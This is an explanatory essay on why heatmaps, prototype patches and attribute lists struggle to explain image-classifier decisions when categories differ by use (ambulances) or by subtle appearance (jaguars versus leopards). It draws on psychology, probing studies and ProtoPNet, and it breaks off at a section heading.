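# Limits of visual explanation when categories differ in ways that are invisible or hard to name

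## What a visual explanation is and what it can leave out

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A visual explanation is what a person is shown as the reason for the result, such as a highlighted region of the picture, a matching piece of another photograph, or a few words about visible features. This works well for a zebra, because the explanation can point to its stripes. Other categories are harder to explain this way. A photograph of an ambulance shows a van with flashing lights and markings, but the van is an ambulance because it is used to carry patients. Jaguars and leopards are different species, but both are big spotted cats, and most people who see them side by side could not say what the difference is.

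Both cases occur in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. The 1,000 categories of its 2012 competition, listed on its *browse synsets* page, include ambulance, police van, moving van, minivan and fire engine, as well as jaguar, leopard and cheetah. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears*, an essay on such classifiers, Khurshudov (2015) describes an early result in which a network labels a leopard correctly and with substantial confidence, with jaguar and cheetah as much less probable alternatives. He admits that he cannot tell the three cats apart himself. A program can thus be right about a distinction that its user cannot make, and it is not obvious what one could show that user as a reason.

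### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a digital picture as a grid of numbers, usually a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. In a convolutional network, the design that dominated the 2010s, small filters slide across this grid. Each filter computes weighted sums of the numbers beneath it and records them in a new grid, called a feature map, which has high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. Later layers apply more filters to these feature maps, and steps in between shrink the grid, so each number deeper in the network depends on a larger area of the picture. Tjoa and Guan (2019) write in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that early feature maps usually respond to lines and curves, and deep ones to things as complex as a human face or a keyboard.

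Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and then mix the lists with one another (Fel, 2024, *Sparks of Explainability*). This lets one corner of the picture interact with the opposite corner in a single step, which a small convolutional filter cannot do.

Either way, the last stage is much the same. The network combines its final features, using different weights for each class, to produce a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The category with the highest score is the answer. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them after each batch of pictures to reduce the error on the labels. Fel gives 25 million adjustable numbers for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 632 million for a large vision transformer.

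This procedure does not attach a word to any internal feature, and the network receives no information about ambulances beyond pixels and labels. It can use anything that separates the ambulances from the other vans in the training photographs, such as the light bar, the lettering or the hospital entrance in the background.

### Three common forms of explanation

An attribution map, often called a saliency map or heatmap, colours each pixel or region according to how strongly it influenced the output. Some methods calculate how much the score would shift if a pixel changed slightly, others cover parts of the picture and measure the change in score, and others use the network's internal activity. Fel objects that all of them show *where* the decisive information was but not *what* it was. Tjoa and Guan add that a highlighted patch containing a cat seems to people an obvious explanation of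 the label "cat", but it doesn't show how the network works internally or account for the possibility that background objects contributed.

A prototype patch is a piece of a training image. The model compares pieces of the new picture with these patches and scores each class by how closely they match, so its explanations take the form "this part looks like that part". Unlike a heatmap, this gives the user an actual example to look at, but the user still has to work out how the two pieces are alike. Wan (2024), in *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, pairs the patches with words, arguing that people naturally combine images and words when they explain things to each other.

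A named attribute is a property with a name in ordinary language, such as "striped" or "has a hooked beak". Some classifiers, called concept bottleneck models, first score a list of named attributes and then predict the class from those scores alone. Other systems get the list from a language model.

Words can be too imprecise to separate similar categories, even though they look like the most explicit of the three forms. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) includes a small case study in which the phrase "fur coat" matches pictures of cats and dogs better than pictures of cars and trucks. The phrase helps separate animals from vehicles, but not cats from dogs. A worse example comes from *LLaFS* (2023), a method that uses a language model to help outline objects in pictures. Its list of features for a cow is a broad face, curved horns and a snout. When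 prompted for other classes with these features, the language model named the cheetah, panther, jaguar, leopard, tiger, lion, cougar and domestic cat, none of which has horns. When prompted for what sets a cow apart from wildebeest, bighorn sheep and goats, it included "domesticated demeanor", which is hard to identify in a photograph.

Descriptions often mix visible and invisible properties in this way. For *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026), researchers sorted by hand the words that vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, use for foods and animal breeds. They classed "portable" and "breakfast" as non-sensory. They counted "sweet" and "aromatic" as sensory, even where the model had inferred them without visual evidence. Someone who sees only the attribute list can't tell which words came from the picture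 and which came from general knowledge about that sort of food.

### What defines a category and what gives it away

Open English WordNet defines *ambulance* as "a vehicle that takes people to and from hospitals", which includes nothing that a camera could record at a glance. Carrying patients is the *defining property*, meaning the property that makes a thing a member of its category. The light bar and the lettering are *recognition cues*, visible features that usually go with the category and help people recognise it but do not define it.

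Ancestry defines an animal species, but dictionary definitions seldom mention it and usually rely on visible cues and geography. Open English WordNet defines the jaguar as a large spotted feline "of tropical America similar to the leopard", which gives its range and what it resembles but not how to tell the two apart. The *Panthera pardus • leopard* entry places the leopard in African and Asian forests and describes its coat as "usually" tawny with black spots, because some leopards are black. Some jaguars are black too, and the name "black panther" covers both.

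People also handle the two sorts of property differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) entry describes a well-known example from developmental psychology, in which people are asked what a dog is after a surgeon alters it to look like a raccoon. Most people, including children, answer that it is still a dog. They make quick judgements by resemblance to a typical example, but override them on reflection. Several philosophers have built this into their theories of concepts. Jylkkä (2008), for instance, defends the view that concepts of natural kinds have a core that determines what they refer to and a separate procedure for identifying members. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now largely accept that people categorise using typical features, remembered examples and small theories, relying on different ones on different occasions.

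It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on the word "defining". Philosophers have a poor record of finding definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and there may be few categories with necessary and sufficient conditions. But the distinction doesn't require complete definitions. Even without a complete definition of "dog", people can know that a dog is still a dog after surgery on its fur.

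A classifier that works from photographs can use only the visible cues. Its training labels usually come from someone who was looking at the same photograph, even though they may appear to record the defining property. *CAR* (2021), a dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars, has a field for each vehicle with the options police, ambulance, fire, construction or neither. The field is meant to record what the vehicle is used for, but the annotator has to judge that from a picture.

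### Four kinds of hard distinction

Some categories depend on a fact outside the image. For example, an ambulance in service and a film company's prop ambulance can be the same make of van with the same lights and stripes, and look identical in a picture. An explanation that refers only to the picture cannot include the fact that distinguishes them.

Other differences are visible but hard to name. For most people, the difference between a jaguar and a leopard is one of these. Khurshudov guesses at body shape, jaw size or tail length, then wonders whether the background might distinguish them. The Collins entry for *jaguar* on Dictionary.com does describe the difference, giving the jaguar "a shorter tail and larger spots" than the leopard. But these are comparisons, so someone with a single photograph needs to remember what a leopard looks like, and the photograph needs to show the tail. Researchers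 also tend to lose such descriptions when they collect attributes automatically. *Finer* (2024), a study of how vision-language models handle look-alike categories, prompts the language model to leave "relative, non-visual attributes like size or weight" out of its list of required features.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) gives a rough measure of how much information can be lost when people describe a picture in words. It used photographs of 200 North American bird species, with sentences that people had written about each photograph. A classifier that used the photographs was right 84% of the time, while one that used only the sentences was right 22% of the time. Chance would be 0.5%, so the sentences contain a good deal of the information needed to identify the species, but far from all of it. Part of the gap is due to the writers' instructions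 rather than the limits of English. Nobody had asked them to tell the species apart, and "This is a white bird with grey wings" is a good description of several.

The same work gives an example of a category that is visible only as a combination of features. An all-black bird with a bright red eye is a Bronzed Cowbird, though many birds are black and many have red eyes. Statistical tendencies raise a similar problem, because members of the category share a family resemblance but no single feature is present in all of them. Attribution maps are poorly suited to such cases because they score each region separately. A heatmap can highlight both the eye and the feathers without showing that neither would have been enough alone. This practice assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify but do not endorse in *Towards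 Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

The last kind of difference is one that even experts had not noticed. Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but eye doctors had not known that these photographs differed by sex, so no one could have written the attribute list in advance. Highlighting a patch of the photograph does not help much either, because specialists have no knowledge to match it against.

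A single category can fall under several of these headings. The jaguar's ancestry lies outside the image, its look is hard to put into words, and its spots only tend to be a certain size. An ambulance is defined by its use, but people recognise it by its combination of van body, lights and lettering, each of which also appears on other vehicles. Which headings apply also depends on who is looking. A zoologist has words for a jaguar's coat that a tourist lacks, and a feature that no expert had noticed may get a name within a year of its discovery.

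### Right, faithful, verifiable

People who ask whether an explanation is good may be asking whether the prediction is right, whether the explanation is *faithful*, or whether it is *verifiable*. A faithful explanation shows what the model relied on, and a verifiable one can be checked by its user with reasonable effort. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks convincing to a person. Plausibility makes all three questions harder to judge, because an explanation can look convincing even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful or unverifiable.

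Faithfulness is the hardest of these to see. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by looking, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same conclusion in a different way. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested by changing the input, for instance by erasing the region that a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) likewise favors systematic intervention over subjective assessment. Such tests are indirect, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results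 can vary from one task or model to another.

Some explanations are not meant to be faithful to the network. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish *introspection*, which explains a label by the activity of a filter inside the network, from *justification*, which cites visible evidence that fits the label, such as the red eye of a western grebe. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts. That choice is reasonable as long as readers don't take the justification as a description of how the network chose the label.

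An explanation makes an answer verifiable if the user can use it to check that the answer is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way through, the user must trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the user can check the answer by following the line. This check can confirm the answer but not refute it, since a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that no path exists. The explanation needed also depends on the question. If the program has to identify the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit is not enough to verify the answer, and the user needs the shortest path to each.

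Fok and Weld also argue that for an isolated decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. They grant that faithful explanations are useful for finding faults in a model or predicting how it will do on new material. They count attribution maps and prototypes for image classifiers among the explanations that do not let a user check the model's answer. The spotted cats show why. A heatmap over the animal's flank directs the user to the spots, which does not help a user who cannot tell a jaguar's spots from a leopard's. Knowing that the cat was photographed wild in the Amazon would identify it as a jaguar, the only one of the two that lives there, but the pixels do not contain that information.

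The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. A hospital camera opens a barrier for ambulances. Its classifier relies entirely on the light bar and the stripe, and if both are painted out of the image, the score for "ambulance" drops sharply. The makers attach two explanations to every result. The first is an attribution map, which highlights the bar and the stripe. The second is a sentence from a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people: "This van is on the ambulance service's register." Two identical vans drive up. One is in service, and the other now belongs to the film company and is no longer on the register. The classifier labels both as ambulances.

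| Van | Explanation | Prediction right? | Faithful? | Verifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In service | Map of light bar and stripe | Yes | Yes | No |
| In service | Sentence about the register | Yes | No | Yes |
| Film company's | Map of light bar and stripe | No | Yes | No |
| Film company's | Sentence about the register | No | No | Yes |

Both explanations look plausible every time. The map is accurate about the classifier but doesn't show a guard which van to let in. The sentence is unrelated to how the classifier works, but the guard can check it against the register in a minute and will find that it is false for the second van. The unfaithful explanation is therefore better for the guard, while an engineer who wants to know how the barrier will respond to a tow truck with a light bar needs the map.

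## Ambulances, a category defined by use

A guard with a register can tell which of two identical vans is an ambulance, because the ambulance service has already decided. Most artefacts, or things that people make, have no register. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes an artefact a boat or a chair. Some point to its function, some to its maker's intention and some to its appearance. A photograph directly shows only the appearance, so the answer affects how much of an explanation of "ambulance" a picture could provide.

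### Function, intention and appearance

Function seems the obvious way to define a category like chairs, which look very different from one another but are nearly all for sitting on. *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (Malt and Johnson, 1989) cites a finding by Rips that people tend to class an object as a lampshade if they are told it was made as one, even if it looks like an umbrella. In *Defining features of natural kinds and artifacts*, people judged whether an object would still be the same kind of thing after one sort of change. Changes of function had a larger effect for artefacts, and changes to chromosomes or molecules had a larger effect for natural kinds. Similarly, in Keil's *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), children old enough to insist that an animal keeps its kind after surgery still accept that a coffeepot can become a bird feeder.

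Malt and Johnson doubted that function was enough to define a category. They imagined a platform six feet high with seats for several people, an awning and a rope ladder. It would provide cheap outdoor seating, roughly what a bench is for, but they expected many people to deny that it was a bench. They then ran two experiments on twelve everyday categories, using descriptions of function that other volunteers had matched to the right category.

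In the first experiment, 40 people read about objects with the normal function but strange features. One was a rubber garment worn over a shirt for warmth, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. People rated whether each object belonged to the category, in this case whether the garment was a sweater, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 meaning that they couldn't decide. Objects with ordinary features averaged 6.58 and the strange ones 4.35. Five of the twelve strange objects were rated below the midpoint, so the normal function was not enough for people to place them in the category.

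The second experiment kept the normal appearance and changed the function. The 56 participants might, for example, judge whether a wedge-shaped object with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides was a boat if it collected samples of marine life and never had people on board. Seven of the twelve objects scored above the midpoint even when the description ruled out the normal function. The average was only 4.14, closer to indecision than to acceptance, but people did not treat the missing function as decisive. In the longer study that Malt and Johnson published in 1992, physical features seemed to matter more than function.

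Malt and Johnson argue that defining a boat's function as carrying anything over water would not distinguish boats from rafts and life preservers, which do the same. This answers a possible objection that the descriptions of function were too narrow.

Bloom proposed a different solution in 1996, the intentional-history theory, which holds that something is a boat if someone made it with the intention of making a boat. The sampling vessel therefore counts as a boat, since its designer presumably set out to build one for an unusual job. Appearance matters as evidence of what the maker intended. Some support comes from research on young children, who usually extend the name of a new object to other objects of the same shape. In *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts*, Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003) gave three-year-olds a reason why two objects had the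 same shape although they were meant to be different kinds, and the children then stopped relying on shape.

Malt and Sloman later found, in four experiments, that the names people give artefacts depend on the conversation they are having. They concluded that speakers choose names to suit their communicative goals, and that this counts against the intentional-history theory. Bloom (2007) replied to them in *More than words*. Malt and Sloman's results call for some caution because their scenarios described particular uses and conversations, which may have led people to think about context even when asked what the object really was. People may also call a crate a table at a picnic without believing that it is one. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) likewise conclude that children, as they develop, use different information to judge what an object is for than to judge which category it belongs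 to.

### A camper and an unmarked van

A retired ambulance still has the orange stripe along its side, but its new owner has put in a bed and a stove and takes it on holiday. A hospital uses a plain white van every day to carry patients. The theories classify these two vehicles differently.

| What decides the kind | Retired ambulance, now a camper | Unmarked van carrying patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
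| Present use | Camper | Ambulance |
| Maker's intention | Ambulance if the builder counts as the maker, camper if the converter does | Van, unless someone fitted it out for patients |
| Appearance | Ambulance | Van |

Defining ambulances by present use gives the answers most people would probably want here, but it fails in other cases. A taxi does not become an ambulance while it takes a woman in labour to hospital. An ambulance with a dead engine is still an ambulance, although it carries nobody. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* accounts for the second case by tying artefacts to an intended function, which they can fail to perform (the article's own example is the telephone). Toyoshima and Koslicki distinguish "canonical artifacts" from "usefacts", which owe their function to how people use them. The white van would be a usefact, at least until a workshop installs a stretcher mount.

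It is hard to classify the camper by its maker's intention because two people could claim to be its maker. Keil's coffeepot suggests that the second person's intention can determine the category if the alteration goes far enough. Adding a bed and a stove is probably enough, but putting a sleeping bag on the old stretcher probably isn't. People may also not feel that there is a right answer. Malt reports that they are more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" of a puzzling artefact than of a puzzling natural kind.

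Defining an ambulance by its use is therefore a simplification, and intended use comes closer than present use. If appearance is part of what makes something an ambulance, as Malt and Johnson's results allow, then a heatmap on the stripe shows a little more than a recognition cue. It still doesn't show enough, because a classifier that relies on stripes and lights will call the camper an ambulance and the hospital's van a van, and both errors will mislead someone who needs an ambulance.

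### What explanations of "ambulance" contain

Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017), in *Network Analysis for Explanation*, built a system that explains in sentences the answers of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. For each category, the system records which of the 256 feature maps in CaffeNet's last convolutional layer respond most often to training pictures in that category. Given a new picture, it selects at most three maps that respond strongly to the picture and are typical of the predicted category. People had already written descriptions of what they saw making each map respond, with "or" between the alternatives.

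For a correctly recognised ambulance, the first reason was that it has "rubber tires or heads of birds". The second was "accumulated fine boxes/circles, large characters or two-tone red/white", and the third was "faces of black dogs or black square windows". A single feature map can respond to both tyres and birds' heads, perhaps because both are dark and round, and the people who labelled the map recorded both. Kuwajima and Tanaka count the explanation as convincing because at least one alternative in each reason is visible in the picture. This tests whether the explanation is plausible, but they assume without testing that the maps they selected are the basis of the network's answer.

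The method in *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) starts from heatmaps. Annotators look at the highlighted areas of many pictures and name what they see there, such as a cross or a light, along with attributes such as "blue". A statistical test then finds which words go with which label. Crowd workers can do the annotation, but the researchers did it themselves for their main comparison. They had considered automating it, but the segmentation program they tried labelled an ambulance as a bus.

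One task was to explain how a network distinguishes ambulances from moving vans. Cramér's V measured the association between a word and the network's answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For a network trained on all of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, "stripe" had the strongest association, at 0.50. After further training on only the two vehicle categories, "light" was strongest at 0.61, with "blue light" at 0.53, "cross" at 0.39 and "road" at 0.32. Combinations also mattered, since in the first network stripes without a light were associated with the answer "moving van".

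This is much more informative than birds' heads, and an engineer could act on it. The word "road", for example, is a warning that the second network may rely on the background. But neither system's output includes patients or hospitals. The questions that Balayn and colleagues want an auditor to be able to ask are also about visible things: whether the model uses the ambulance's overall shape, or the sign and the flashing light. Even their example of how people think of an ambulance is a "car-shaped object" with a red cross or a blue star.

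But we can infer little about the networks from this omission, because in both studies people described image regions or the patterns that excite a feature map, and nobody looking at a patch of orange paint would write "takes people to hospital". If a network did represent what ambulances are for, these methods would not reveal it. Finding out requires a method that doesn't depend on what a person can see in a patch.

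### Reading function from a network's activity

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's internal activity, while the network itself stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity contains information about the property. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) used probes in *Seeing What Tastes Good* to test how much networks that process images, text or both encode about everyday objects, including facts that no photograph shows.

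The researchers began with a well-known collection of properties that people had listed for everyday things, such as "is green", "is eaten" or "grows on trees". Dropping rare properties and merging near-duplicates left 278 attributes. People list only what comes to mind, so the original lists included teeth for tigers, for example, but not for cats. To fill such gaps, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o decide whether each attribute fits each of 1,854 kinds of object, which took more than 515,000 questions. This raised the number of kinds labeled as tasting good from 28 to 335.

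To represent an object such as a chair, they ran many photographs of it through an image network and averaged the results into one list of numbers. For a language model, they used the object's name, in most cases embedded in ten sentences. They trained one probe per attribute on some of the objects and tested it on the others, so the probe for "is eaten" was tested on foods that were not in its training data. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They then subtracted the score expected from guessing based only on the attribute's frequency, and called the remainder selectivity. Swin-V2, an image network, had an average F1 of 58.4, of which guessing accounts for 11.4, leaving a selectivity of 47.0.

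| Network | Input during training | Average selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP, untrained | None | 15.4 |
| Max ViT | 1.3 million images with category labels | 29.0 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 44.5 |
| Swin-V2 | 14 million images | 47.0 |
| SigLIP | 4 billion images with sentences | 50.1 |
| GloVe | Text | 39.1 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |

Image networks do surprisingly well without text. Oneata and colleagues describe DINOv2 and Swin-V2 as trained without labels or text. Averaged over all 278 attributes, both come near Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters, and beat GloVe, an older method of representing words. These averages don't depend on colour and shape making up for poor results on function. Even on functional and encyclopaedic attributes, the image networks generally did better than the older word representations and held up well against the language models.

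This is the best evidence that a network trained on pictures can capture something about what things are for. Pictures show chairs near tables and food on plates, and things with the same purpose often share parts, such as handles, blades or wheels. A network that has seen millions of pictures could plausibly group objects in ways that match their uses. If so, "because it carries patients" might not be an explanation that only a person or a language model could add.

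One result in the table is less encouraging for the classifiers in the ambulance studies. Max ViT, trained on the same 1,000 categories as those classifiers, had a selectivity of only 29.0, less than twice that of a network with random weights. A version trained on a larger set of labelled pictures reached 43.3, so training on labels can't by itself explain the low score. Still, DINOv2's success doesn't reliably show what a standard ImageNet classifier has learned.

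### Function or its visible company

Oneata and colleagues themselves raise a more general difficulty. A probe learns from a list of the objects that have an attribute, so it can rely just as well on anything else those objects have in common. Everything on the list for "tastes sweet" is food, which is easy to recognise by sight, so a probe that has learned only "looks like food" will get most sweet things right without any information about sweetness. A similar shortcut exists for "eats grass", because everything on that list is an animal.

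To see how far this goes, they calculated how much of each attribute's list falls within a single broad category, such as food or animals, and correlated this share with the probes' success. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.59 for the trained networks and 0.34 for the untrained one. Squaring these figures shows that the shortcut is associated with roughly a sixth to a third of the variation in success for the trained networks, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The measure is conservative because it covers only broad categories. If a probe has learned "boxy, with wheels and windows" instead of "carries passengers", a category as broad as "vehicle" would capture that shortcut only in part.

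Some individual results suggest the same mechanism. The probes for Swin-V2 and for the image half of CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, both classified a tablecloth as having four legs, most likely because photographs of tablecloths tend to include tables. Nearly everything that "tastes sweet" is food, and on that attribute Swin-V2 scored slightly higher than Gemma, at 72.9 against 71.8. Things that are "dangerous" include animals, weapons and chemicals, and there Gemma scored 51.0 against 38.7 for Swin-V2. Two attributes are weak evidence, and the text half of CLIP did no better than Swin-V2 on danger, but the results fit the idea that images do best where function and appearance coincide.

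An experiment to separate the two readings would need cases where function and appearance don't match. For "carries people", researchers could train the probe only on vehicles, with buses and taxis as positive cases and bulldozers and cement mixers as negative ones, then test it on other kinds of object, such as stretchers, lifts and saddles, mixed with shelves and crates. The probe should still do well if it had found something like the function, but no better than chance if it had found the look of a passenger vehicle. A second test would use vehicles that look alike, such as an ambulance and an ice-cream van of the same make, with their stripes and lights digitally swapped. If the swap changes the probe's output for "carries patients", the probe has been relying on those markings and lights.

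In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) ran an experiment of this sort on colour, which is easier to test because a computer can remove it from a picture. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, turned them grey and evened out the brightness. They then trained probes to name the typical colour and tested them on objects they had not seen. Probes on DINOv2's best layer were right for 77.0% of the original pictures and 43.8% of the grey ones. Always guessing white, the most common colour, would have scored 14%. A further test used pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. Once these were turned grey, probes could still recover the typical colour but not the false one.

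Image networks can register a property that is absent from the picture. In most of the networks, 55 to 65% of the colour probe's answers matched the typical colour of the object a second probe had identified, even where that identification was wrong. Registering typical colour therefore seems to depend largely on recognising the object. If function works similarly, a network might recognise an ambulance from its stripes and lights and only afterwards register "carries patients", so the function would follow from the recognition and would not explain it. Chen and colleagues warn that function may need different controls than colour does, and that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information in its final answer.

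To show that the network uses what the probe reads, researchers would also have to alter that part of the network's activity, leave the activity for stripes and lights alone, and check whether the score for "ambulance" falls.

### What people and networks weigh

Probes measure what someone could extract from a network. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) instead measured what counts most when a network treats two things as alike. They used 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures, covering the same 1,854 kinds of object that Oneata and colleagues used. To simulate 20 million choices by VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they calculated which two of three pictures produced the most similar activity near its output and counted the third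 as the odd one out.

For each set of choices, the researchers derived a short list of dimensions and scored every object on each one, so that the scores predict the choices. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters from the same laboratory, who did not know which dimensions came from where, sorted them into visual ("round", "green"), semantic ("food-related", "technology") and mixed. They agreed about 82% of the time. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people. VGG-16 and four other networks had a larger share of visual or mixed dimensions than people did.

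People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons, and dimensions that looked equivalent differed. On the animal dimension, people consistently gave animals high scores, while the network gave some animals very low scores and gave high scores to cages and wire mesh. A cage is a fair cue that a photograph contains an animal, just as a hospital entrance is a fair cue for an ambulance, but a cage is not what makes something an animal.

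Mahner and colleagues also examined the network's dimensions with heatmaps and with artificial images designed to score as high as possible. Both seemed to confirm that the dimensions meant what their labels suggested. Discrepancies such as the cages emerged only when the researchers compared the human and network scores.

People may still rely mainly on visual features when they recognise an ambulance at a glance. Mahner and colleagues leave this question open, since recognising an object is a different task from judging similarity. A driver who pulls over probably does so because of the lights and the siren. Unlike the networks, though, the driver can also say what an ambulance is for, and can take back the label on learning that the van is now a camper. The networks' visual bias isn't fixed either. It was smaller in CLIP, and according to *Aligning machine and human visual representations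 across abstraction levels* (2025), adding human knowledge to networks makes them more consistent with people's judgements.

These results are compatible with those of Oneata and colleagues. A network's activity can contain enough information for a probe to predict function fairly well, even when the network relies mostly on visual features in its own comparisons. The second fact matters more for an explanation, because "This is an ambulance because it carries patients" may define the category as well as any short phrase can and still give the wrong reason for the network's choice of label.

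## Why a highlighted patch may not separate a jaguar from a leopard

The difference between a jaguar and a leopard is visible in many photographs, unlike the purpose of an ambulance, which can't be photographed. Even when an explanation highlights that difference, a viewer who has never compared the two cats may see only spotted fur.

### How the two cats differ

Zoologists can name several differences between jaguars and leopards. Both cats have rosettes, rings of dark marks on the flanks. A jaguar's rosettes are larger, darker and fewer, with thicker lines. They often have one or more small dots inside, while a leopard's are usually empty. The jaguar is also more heavily built, with stockier limbs and a squarer head. Its tail is 45 to 75 cm long, the shortest of any big cat's, while a leopard's is about 60 to 100 cm.

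So the difference can be described. A tourist who learns to look for dots inside the rings can probably sort most clear photographs correctly within a few minutes. Before that, the tourist has neither the phrase nor the habit of looking inside the rings.

These descriptions are less precise than they sound, though. Rosettes tend to be circular in East African leopards, squarish in southern African ones and larger in Asian ones, so whether a jaguar's rosettes count as "larger" depends on the leopard it is compared with. The two species' tail lengths overlap. Jaguars in one reserve on Mexico's Pacific coast weigh around 50 kg, which would be ordinary for a male leopard. Apart from the dots inside a jaguar's rosettes, most of these cues are tendencies, and even the dots vary from one rosette to the next.

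Black jaguars and leopards are even harder to tell apart. They have rosettes too, but dark pigment hides them, so the best cue is barely visible in many photographs. About 11% of leopards are black, and on the Malay Peninsula most are. A viewer has to rely on the cat's build, the shape of its head, or where the picture was taken, and location doesn't help if the cat is in a zoo.

A leopard is defined by its ancestry, and looks are an unreliable guide to ancestry. By the late 19th century, observers in India had repeatedly recorded black and spotted leopard cubs in the same litter. The zoologist Reginald Pocock concluded from shared anatomy that the jaguar and the leopard were each other's closest relatives. Some later genetic analyses instead pair the jaguar with the lion, whose adult coat is plain, although others put the lion closer to the leopard. An image classifier can label the cats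 without resolving their ancestry, by using any visible pattern that goes with the labels. The user has to find out which pattern it used.

### How ProtoPNet compares patches

Prototype patches seem well suited to such cases, because they show the user an example without needing a name for it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known classifier of this kind.

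A convolutional network turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map with 7 rows and 7 columns. Each of the 49 positions holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, that roughly describes what is in that part of the picture. A prototype is another list of the same length. The program compares the two lists by squaring the differences between corresponding numbers and adding them up. The result is the squared distance, d², which is zero if the lists are identical.

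A formula then converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A perfect match gets a very high score, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. The program calculates this score for all 49 positions and keeps only the highest, which measures how strongly the prototype is present *somewhere* in the picture. To score each class, it multiplies each prototype's similarity by that class's weight for the prototype and adds up the results. Each class has ten prototypes of its own.

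Training has three stages. In the first, the network and the prototypes change together. The training rule rewards the network if each picture has a patch close to some prototype of its own class, and penalises it if a patch is close to a prototype of another class. In the second stage, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same class, so it can show the prototype to a user as a piece of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts the weights, mostly pushing those between a prototype and other classes towards zero. The model then relies less on reasoning such as "this is a jaguar because it isn't a cheetah".

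In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. ProtoPNet was tested with six underlying networks on a collection of 200 bird species, and it correctly classified 76 to 80% of cropped photographs, depending on the network. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes, and slightly higher for two of the six.

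ProtoPNet has an advantage over a heatmap calculated afterwards because its similarity scores are part of the calculation that produces the answer. In that sense the explanation is faithful, but it is less clear what a user can learn from it.

### Two patches of spotted fur

Suppose someone trains a ProtoPNet on big cats and gives it a new photograph. The closest jaguar prototype and the closest leopard prototype are both patches of flank, at squared distances of 0.5 and 0.6. Their similarities are log(1.5/0.5), or about 1.10, and log(1.6/0.6), or about 0.98.

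The model therefore favours "jaguar". If these were the only two prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the final step that turns scores into probabilities would give the jaguar 53%. If each species had ten prototypes and all ten pairs had the same small gap, the probability of "jaguar" would rise to 76%. The model would then be fairly confident, but the user would see twenty pictures of spotted fur, ten of them with slightly higher numbers.

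The display doesn't show what causes the gap between 0.5 and 0.6. Each distance is a sum of at least 128 squared differences, none of which has a name. The jaguar patch may be closer because its rosettes contain dots or have thick lines. It may also be closer because both photographs are slightly blurred or have similar green leaves behind the animals.

Chen and colleagues have a partial remedy for prototypes that show background. They found that a prototype usually shows background when the training patches nearest to it come from several classes, and the program can remove such prototypes automatically. This would remove a prototype of blue sky, but it might not remove one of rainforest leaves if nearly all the jaguars in the training set stood in front of such leaves, because the nearest patches would then all come from jaguar pictures.

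The grid also makes small markings harder to isolate. Seven positions across 224 pixels gives one every 32 pixels, and a square that size probably holds several rosettes if the whole cat is in the frame. Each position also draws on a wider area than its square. Since ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype, it doesn't count how often the prototype occurs. A zoologist would mention that a jaguar has fewer rosettes than a leopard, but the model can use this difference only if the spacing shows within a single patch.

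### What drives a match

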